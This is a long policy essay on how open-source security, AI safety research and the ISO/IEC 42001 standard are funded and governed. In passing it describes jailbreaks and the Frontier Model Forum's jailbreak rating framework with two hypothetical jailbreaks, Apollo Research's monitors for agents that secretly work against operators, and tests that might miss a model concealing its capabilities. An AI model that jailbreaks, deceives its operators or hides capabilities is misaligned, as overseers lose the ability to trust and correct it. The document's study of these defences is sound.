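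Matt Caswell, an OpenSSL developer, later told SecurityWeek that nearly all the initial funding the project received after Heartbleed had ended, and that stable long-term funding was still a challenge. Some companies continued to lend staff, and others sponsored work towards government certification of the library.

### Promises after Log4j

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, succeeded the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020. It announced $10 million in new commitments in October 2021. Within two months the industry faced another emergency. Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record events, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The foundation then appealed for far more money than it had raised in October.

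In May 2022 the OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) at a meeting with companies and US officials. The plan aimed to make software development safer, find and fix flaws faster, and get the fixes installed sooner. The Linux Foundation estimated the cost at about $150 million over two years and announced that Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware had pledged more than $30 million.

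In TechTarget's interview *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), the OpenSSF's general manager, Brian Behlendorf, said that the $150 million was a goal experts had worked out in about three weeks, and that the $30 million was in pledges, not cash. He had hoped that cyber insurers might contribute, but such deals took a long time to arrange.

The money that reached projects is easier to trace at Alpha-Omega, another Linux Foundation fund. Its Alpha programme pays for security staff at large open-source organisations, such as the Python Software Foundation. Omega was designed to automatically scan 10,000 important projects for flaws.

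| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | About $150 million | Cost of the two-year plan |
| May 2022 | Over $30 million | Company pledges towards the plan |
| 2022 | $7.5 million | Money raised by Alpha-Omega |
| 2022 | About $2 million | Alpha grants |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | Alpha-Omega grants to 14 projects |
| 2022 to March 2026 | Over $20 million | All Alpha-Omega grants |

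Alpha-Omega gave away about $5 million a year over four years, while the plan called for $75 million. The comparison leaves out other grants and the value of company engineers and services, which made up part of the pledges. Nobody appears to have published a full account of what each company delivered. Aeva Black, who led open-source security at the US cybersecurity agency CISA for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive that the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". Amazon said it was investing more than it had just after Log4j.

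Black blames part of the shortfall on the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, when several companies began moving engineers from open-source security to AI products. Microsoft did not dispute this but said it was still deeply involved, and Google said it continued to invest substantially. SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice before leaving, whereas a company that had only promised to provide engineers could reassign them as soon as it had a more profitable use for them.

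Alpha-Omega intended its grants to become unnecessary. Behlendorf expected open-source organisations to pay for their own security teams once they had seen the benefits. That is plausible for a large foundation with its own sponsors, but less so for a library that one volunteer maintains.

### AI-found flaws and the PHP emergency

AI has made flaws much easier to find. According to AWS, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Maintainers still have to check each report, write a repair that does not break other programs, and release it. They also receive many worthless AI-generated reports and proposed repairs.

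In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million, through Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF, to help maintainers deal with security findings. The Linux Foundation (2026) said AI tools were producing more findings than maintainers could handle. The donors were therefore helping to pay for a burden their own products had increased. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed practical help sorting the reports. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a separate fund that supported 67 projects.

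Seven months later, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, tested these arrangements. Both allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that signs of one flaw had appeared in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in several years, which a German government agency paid for. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix because every option risked breaking existing websites, creating new weaknesses or forcing changes to many add-ons. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood the code had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

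李 (2026), in *AI攻破PHP，是1500亿对70万的碾压*, gives the later timeline of the PHP emergency. On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began examining PHP under an OpenAI programme. It reported a working attack on August 11, and the company Wiz independently found the same flaws eight days later. PHP planned to release fixes on October 21, but details leaked the day before. One software supplier published fixed versions more than six hours early, and attackers began probing websites before the official release. Several governments took sites offline. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that a wave of mass hacking had been largely averted.

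An audit had thus produced a warning two years earlier, but PHP had too few people with the time and knowledge to act on it. More money could have paid for more developers, but it would not by itself have settled the disagreement over which repair to choose, and it could not have made website owners install the repair. 李 cites a survey conducted after the release, in which 80.7 percent of the PHP servers surveyed in China were running versions so old that PHP no longer issued repairs for them.

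The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, aimed to raise $700,000 for 2026. OpenAI had promised $1 billion that September, more than 1,400 times as much, to help organisations with limited security resources. *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that PHP had only one full-time employee. *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, a PHP Architect podcast released in November, covered how the foundation's existing funding had prepared PHP for the emergency. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security.

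## Existing funds for AI safety research: the Frontier Model Forum and the Alignment Project

Like the backers of open-source security, AI developers have voluntarily pooled money for safety research. Four developers and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, now manages the fund. It also helps its members warn one another about dangers and has started to publish documents that resemble standards. Some of those four developers also contribute to the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, has led the programme since July 2025.

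### An association of developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies, but xAI, which later signed the White House accord, had no seat on its board in December 2025.

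The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of representatives of its member companies. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the board had six members, four of whom worked in policy or public affairs at their companies. For tax purposes the Forum is a business association, though it does not lobby. Its members paid $2 million in fees in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 per company, half the minimum that SEMATECH charged in the 1980s. A budget of $3 million a year can pay for a small staff to convene experts and write reports, but not for a laboratory.

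### The AI Safety Fund

The money for research grants came separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the four founding companies as donors, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave the total but not each donor's share. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and they presented the fund as part of keeping that promise.

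The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced that Meridian had invited the first grantees and would hold open calls later. The fund would support only research on models already deployed.

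Meridian called for a second set of proposals in late 2024, on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and AI-generated content. In June 2025, before announcing the winners, it said it was closing down. The Forum took over the fund and awarded the grants that November, about a year after the call. By then the models that applicants had proposed to study were no longer the most capable.

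| | Recipients | Amount | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 12 | $4 million | $330,000 |
| Second round, 2025 | 11 | Over $5.2 million | $470,000 |
| Both rounds | 23 | Over $9.2 million | $400,000 |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second-round winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their operators' wishes. These "black box" monitors do not need access to the model's internal computations. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. University of Illinois researchers are studying the security risks of agents that can operate a computer, and a University of Toronto project examines whether groups of AI agents can regulate one another's behavior through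 sanctions. Four other projects, at Caltech, Faculty AI, FutureHouse and SecureBio, deal wholly or partly with biology or large-scale harm.

The Forum's annual report put the fund's total at $12 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million after the two rounds, before subtracting Meridian's costs. The executive director's letter in the same report says more than $10 million had been allocated, so the balance may be below $2 million. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Two years after its launch, the fund had committed most of its money, and the Forum had announced no regular contributions to replace it.

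### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the fund's best-known products is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether AI models can help people work with viruses. SecureBio, a US non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, completed it in early 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. For example, a model might have to work out from a picture of a dish of infected cells what has gone wrong with an experiment. Laboratory workers learn much of this from colleagues and by trial and error, so a model that can teach it may remove an obstacle for someone who has only read the textbooks.

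For each question, the model or person has to pick all the correct statements from a list, which makes high scores difficult. In SecureBio's April 2025 paper, virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists.

Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions. Access is restricted because the subject is sensitive and to make it harder for developers to spoil the test by training on the answers. Anthropic has used the test to assess new Claude models, and xAI reported a score for Grok 4 in 2025. xAI is not among the fund's named donors, so it used a test that its rivals had helped pay for, though those rivals are also safer if xAI knows what its models can do.

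A high score does not show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory. To test this, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, funded a study in which beginners attempted a multi-step laboratory procedure. One group could use a leading AI model, and the other could use only the internet. The difference in their success rates would measure how much the model helped. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the findings and decide when to release them. Such a study costs far more than a set of questions, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the study ends.

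The fund also paid the consultancy Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025 the Forum was still reviewing whether it could safely publish them, and it still described them as under review in its annual report that December.

### Sharing warnings and rating jailbreaks

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards). The agreement also covers signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development.

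By February 2026, members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum provides a confidential channel and legal rules designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. But the agreement is voluntary, and the update does not specify how often or how quickly companies share information. Outsiders cannot tell whether a member shares its most serious findings or only the harmless ones.

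The arrangement is a club good, because only signatories receive the warnings. An attacker who loses access to a member's model can turn to a competitor that was never warned about the technique. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. In a May 2026 brief, it argued against treating such exchanges as incident reporting. It considers information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate tasks, and warns that a scheme that combines them could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

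Much of the Forum's other work describes good practice. It has published reports on how developers should test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use outside assessors. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts and those they should keep private. These documents could supply material for a standard, but no recognised standards body has approved them.

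The Forum came closest to a detailed technical standard in November 2026, with a method for rating jailbreaks that expose cybersecurity capabilities. Until then, two companies could give the same jailbreak different ratings, and a security team might spend its time on a trivial one while a serious one stayed open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* names four categories, which assessors score and then combine to place a jailbreak in a tier:

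| Category | What an assessor needs to judge |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do |
| Capability scope | How wide a range of restricted tasks it opens up |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can use it once they have it |
| Ease of discovery | How easily someone else could find it |

A single "severity" score for jailbreaks would hide differences in how hard they are to find, how easily they spread, and how much they help an attacker. In one hypothetical case, anyone can paste a sentence into a chatbot and get it to explain a well-known software flaw. This jailbreak is easy to find and use, but it gives an attacker little help. In a second hypothetical case, an expert needs weeks to construct a prompt that makes the model write working attacks on many kinds of system. If the finished prompt is easy to copy, it could become the greater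 danger as soon as someone posts it online.

Software security has had common severity scores for years, such as those Walden used for OpenSSL's flaws. Their value depends on different people giving the same flaw similar scores. The Forum says it will test whether people do this for jailbreaks, and it is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. Anthropic had published its own draft scale in July, noting that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

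Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the Forum's framework at its release. None of their statements commits a company to fixing a jailbreak of a given tier within a set time. A buyer or regulator could add such a deadline.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research seeks ways to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The AI Safety Fund has concentrated on testing existing models, while the Alignment Project also funds theory and new ways of building models. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with about £15 million. The first backers included a Canadian government institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and AWS would supply computing resources.

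Another £12 million followed in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders also joined, but the government did not publish their individual contributions.

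Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. They could also request cloud computing and credits for commercial models. This support matters because a university department may be able to afford a researcher but not the hardware for large experiments. For-profit companies could receive venture capital in return for shares.

Applications went through two stages. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria, all of which applicants had to meet: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to do the work with the money requested. UK AISI then assigned each shortlisted team one of its own researchers, who spent about a month helping to improve the plan and budget. A separate panel judged the finished applications.

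The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded, but more than half of those shortlisted did. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

The announcement describes three of them:

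- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. One of their questions is how to use the fact that a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer cannot do with a person.
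- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing ones produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

It is too early to judge the results, because UK AISI named the winners only in February 2026 and expected most projects to last 6 to 24 months. Some of the work may never lead to a method developers can use, which is normal for basic research and one reason a company might not pay for it alone.

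The Alignment Project keeps more control over its money than a fund that makes donations. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the project normally pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. This protects the taxpayer but is awkward for a small group that must pay salaries before it is reimbursed, so UK AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. Grantees own their inventions, but the project receives a free licence to use them and let others use them. This makes it harder for a grantee to withhold a useful safety method, which is important if the purpose is to help every developer.

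UK AISI and the government both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Like the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project has so far been a large one-off effort, so a university that wants to hire a researcher for five years cannot rely on it.

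### Philanthropy and the companies' own budgets

Philanthropists now spend far more than either shared fund. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* projects more than $1 billion for 2026.

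| Programme | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million (about $5 million) | One round of 20 grants |
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million | Since October 2023 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Since July 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | $160 million | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety commitments | $351 million | 2025 |

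The systemic safety grants instead fund work to protect services such as finance, health care and transport from AI-related disruption. Each grant is worth up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

Resolution is a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist. Its grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve another grant, of $10 million, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from only one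 person besides the main investigator.

This is much faster than the AI Safety Fund, which took a year, or the Alignment Project, which took seven months from its launch to its first awards. An open competition gives unknown researchers a chance and makes favouritism harder, but it takes longer. Coefficient Giving's approach relies on the judgement of a few employees at one organisation, and Resolution has no other funder yet.

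Even these sums are small beside the budgets of the large AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in its 2024 annual accounts, or about $5.6 million an hour. At that rate it would spend the whole AI Safety Fund in a little over two hours, the Alignment Project's £27 million in under seven, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion in about a week. Alphabet's figure covers every product from search to self-driving cars and includes the company's own safety research, which it does not report separately, so the comparison cannot show what share goes to safety. Still, a company of this size could have paid for either shared fund on its own without straining its budget. Contributions are therefore low more because companies are not required to pay than because they lack money, and the planned standards authority would instead charge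 dues based on revenue.

The companies have not all contributed, either:

| Forum member | Named donor to the AI Safety Fund | Named backer of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the AI Safety Fund began, and any of the six companies may support safety research in other ways. Still, Meta can use the results of both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, though it is not listed as a backer of either.

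### Company influence over the research

Companies that fund safety research could steer it without anyone rejecting a particular proposal. Donors can decide which subjects receive a call for applications, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid work that would embarrass the donors. A fund might then pay for many useful tests but very little research on, for example, whether developers should delay a release.

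Some features of the AI Safety Fund invite this suspicion. Its rules barred grantees from studying models before deployment, when a bad result could do the most to change a company's plans. There may have been a practical reason for this, since few outsiders can get access to such models. The fund's main safeguard was Meridian, which stood between the donors and the grantees. Since Meridian closed, an association whose board consists of company representatives has managed the money. The Forum called its review of the second round rigorous, but its announcement did not name the reviewers or explain how it handled conflicts of interest.

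Little in the grants suggests that the research agenda goes easy on developers. Apollo's monitors check for deception by the companies' own products, and the virology test produced a result that developers would not want to publicize. However, both projects study what models do, which developers need to know anyway, and neither examines the companies' decisions.

The Alignment Project has stronger protections. A government institute runs it, and researchers who helped applicants prepare do not sit on the panel that makes the final assessment. UK AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's $7.5 million did not influence the selection process and only allowed the project to fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI contributed after applications had closed, which supports this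 claim. A company that promises money before a call opens would have more opportunity to shape it.

These protections have gaps. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to support a project it disliked, though another funder might still support it. Funders can set different contract terms, and UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. Both have useful expertise but also ties to companies that the research may affect.

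In-kind support can narrow a researcher's choices more directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. Researchers cannot use the credits to pay an assistant or buy computing from a competitor.

Replacing company money with philanthropy would not entirely remove the problem. Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's private donors, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Resolution expects a wave of new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Many future grants for independent safety research may therefore come from fortunes that depend on the success of the companies under study. Having several funders with separate reviewers would reduce any one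 funder's power, as would a rule that grantees may publish unwelcome results.

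## ISO/IEC 42001: how an international AI standard is written, paid for and certified

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Companies can hire an independent certifier to confirm that they follow it. ISO and IEC already had committees, voting rules and a worldwide network of certifiers when they turned to AI, whereas the backers of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project had to make new arrangements for spending their money.

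### Drafting and voting

SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote 42001, is part of JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC handle information technology. ISO says SC 42 was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The subcommittee had published 45 standards by April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page from iTeh Standards, which sells them.

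The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. A country usually settles its position in a "mirror committee" of local experts. For example, India's national standards body, BIS, comments on SC 42's drafts through a committee called LITD 30. An AI developer has no vote of its own, but it can nominate employees to its country's committee and to the working group that writes the text. A company with offices in several countries can nominate employees to several national committees.

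International organisations can also take part as liaisons, which may comment on drafts but not vote. SC 42's liaisons include the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons (a consortium that develops AI benchmarks), but not the Frontier Model Forum.

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages of a standard in their *Directives*, the rules for all their committees:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for comments or votes | Condition for moving on |
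|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or other eligible organisation asks for a new standard | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting agree, and at least four or five of them commit experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No set period | Agreement within the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
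| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and can ask for technical changes | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as for enquiry |

ISO requires participating members, the countries that have signed up to work on a committee, to vote on that committee's enquiry drafts. Suppose 30 of them vote on a draft, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has the required two-thirds majority of participating members, with 70 percent in favour, but it fails because 30 percent of all votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. If ten countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22.5 percent and the draft passes. Votes from countries that did none of the drafting can therefore save a draft that would otherwise fail. ISO does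 not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments.

The *Directives* define consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to such opposition. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail, and the objector can then appeal.

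The comment periods and votes usually add up to 38 weeks. Writing the text and answering comments take much longer, so an ISO standard typically takes about three years. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a committee can request one extension of up to a year. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes this slow pace as a particular problem for AI. By the time a three-year project ends, developers have replaced the models its experts had in mind at the start.

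### Experts, fees and sales

The *Directives* count four kinds of cost: spending by national bodies, the offices in Geneva, travel, and the time of the experts. ISO's accounts show mainly the second. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* gives its income for 2024:

| Source of income | CHF million (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees from national bodies | 22.6 | 45% |
| Royalties on ISO standards sold by national bodies | 14.9 | 30% |
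| ISO's own net sales | 7.0 | 14% |
| Money for specific activities, such as training in poorer countries | 5.3 | 11% |
| Total | 49.9 | 100% |

ISO published 1,533 new standards that year and spent CHF 44.6 million on its operations, or about CHF 29,000 per standard. It spends so little because the experts' employers pay for most of the writing. As a hypothetical example, if 40 experts each worked on a standard for 15 days a year over three years, and a day of their time cost CHF 1,000, their employers would contribute CHF 1.8 million. Even a much smaller group would cost more than ISO spends per standard.

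Any company could free ride on this work, but many send experts partly because participants learn the requirements early and have a chance to shape them, a private benefit of the kind Olson described. This solves much of the funding problem without compulsory dues. It also gives companies that can spare a specialist for several weeks a year more influence than universities or consumer groups that struggle to pay for travel.

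ISO (2023) charges CHF 225 for the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001. This is trivial for a developer, but it discourages students, journalists and members of the public from checking what a certified company has promised. If ISO published its standards for free, it would have to replace the 44 percent of its income that comes from sales and royalties. A body funded by dues from AI developers could give its standards away.

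### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, chooses measures to deal with them, and keeps records. Later it audits itself, reports the results to senior managers and corrects what went wrong.

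An annex lists 38 controls, meaning measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. The contents pages of the final draft by ISO/IEC (2023) show how they are distributed:

| Subject | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Reviewing the company's AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for people to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documenting computing resources |
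| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on society |
| Life cycle of AI systems | 9 | Verification and validation |
| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Communicating incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities between them |

A company does not have to adopt every control, but it must list those it has chosen in a "statement of applicability" and justify any it leaves out. It can also add its own controls. The published text (ISO/IEC, 2023) "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so that a hospital using one diagnostic tool and a company training frontier models can both follow it.

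The control on verification and validation is an example of this flexibility. It requires a company to define and document its checks on whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the control prescribes no particular measures, and that the standard never mentions hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

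Suppose two companies sell chatbots and have both identified requests for help with weapons as a risk. The first writes 2,000 test questions and forbids a release unless the model refuses at least 99 percent of them. The second writes 50 questions and accepts 80 percent. Both companies keep the results and have a manager who approves releases. Both can satisfy the control, because the standard doesn't set the number of questions or the pass mark.

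An auditor might choose several recent releases and ask for the test records, the manager's approval and the reasons for any exceptions. If the first company had once skipped its test to meet a deadline, the auditor could report a nonconformity, even though its chatbot was probably safer. The auditor could justifiably object to the second company's 80 percent mainly if it conflicted with that company's own policy or risk assessment.

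### The audit and the auditors

Certification begins with a two-stage audit. In the first stage, which typically takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and other documents to see whether the company is ready. In the second, auditors interview employees, observe how they work and collect evidence that the controls operate, according to *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

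A certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial one, often two to five days, depending on how many employees the system covers. The auditors usually check only a sample of the controls.

For the first 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, certifiers had a general standard for auditing management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but no international standard specifically for auditing AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, provided one. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needed its own criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff.

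The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers the technical knowledge auditors need, their conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is fit to audit AI companies. This should make it harder for a certifier to win customers by offering a two-day audit from someone who knows nothing about AI. But companies still choose and pay their certifiers, so a certifier known to be strict may lose business.

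Several large AI companies sought certification early. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had obtained a certificate for some of its AI services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. European standards bodies have since adopted 42001, and Slovenia's SIST (2026) sells its own edition. However, the standards supporting the EU's AI Act are a separate project. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes how to assign responsibility for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

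### Why a certificate says little about a model

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding technical assessments to these audits and notes that 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. An auditor can confirm that a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and acts on the results, but still not know whether the tests would catch a model that conceals what it can do.

The scope of a certificate also matters, because a company could certify the department that sells a chatbot and leave out the researchers who train the underlying model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that some accredited certificates do cover model development. It also notes that 42001 does not address how well staff understand their work, which is a growing concern as AI systems take over more of the research.

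A certificate can still be useful. A developer with no written release criteria can release a model without anyone having to justify the decision. A certified developer has to appoint someone to be responsible, and it has records that a regulator or court can later examine. But these benefits depend on what the company chooses to require of itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a much deeper examination, in which outsiders use non-public information to assess a developer's systems and verify its safety claims. At the higher levels of assurance it recommends, auditors would work inside the company for months and inspect its systems as well as its procedures. Such audits would reveal more about a model than 42001 certification, but they would cost more and require expertise that few certifiers have.

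### What ISO/IEC 27001 suggests about demand

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, shows how widely a voluntary certificate can spread. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a management system. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls on subjects such as backups, access rights and malware. ISO's annual survey counted 5,797 valid certificates at the end of 2006 and 71,549 at the end of 2022.

Companies often seek the certificate because customers ask for it. A bank that buys software from 200 suppliers cannot inspect them all, so it may accept a certificate in place of a long questionnaire. Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance lists answering clients' questions about AI risk as one reason to adopt 42001. A company that already has 27001 can reuse much of its management system, since the two standards share a structure. ISO sells them as a package at a 10 percent discount.

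Most software companies can afford the audit itself. Under the rules for 27001 certifiers, a company with 100 employees in scope starts at 12 auditor-days, which certifiers adjust for complexity. At an assumed $1,500 a day, the first audit costs $18,000. Two surveillance audits, each a third as long, add $12,000, for a total of $30,000 over three years. The employees' time and any new security measures usually cost more than the audits.

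For a frontier developer, $30,000 or even ten times as much is negligible. Losing a large corporate customer over a missing certificate would cost far more, so procurement can make a cheap standard almost compulsory. Procurement is less certain to have that effect for a standard that delays a model's release by three months, because customers might prefer to buy a newer model from a competitor.

### Do certified companies behave differently?

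Certification could change what companies do, merely identify those that were already well run, or produce written procedures that nobody follows. Most of the evidence comes from the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001), because companies have used them for decades and regulators collect data on accidents and pollution.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching similar companies removes only some of the differences between the two groups. For example, a company with ambitious managers may both seek a certificate and grow quickly.

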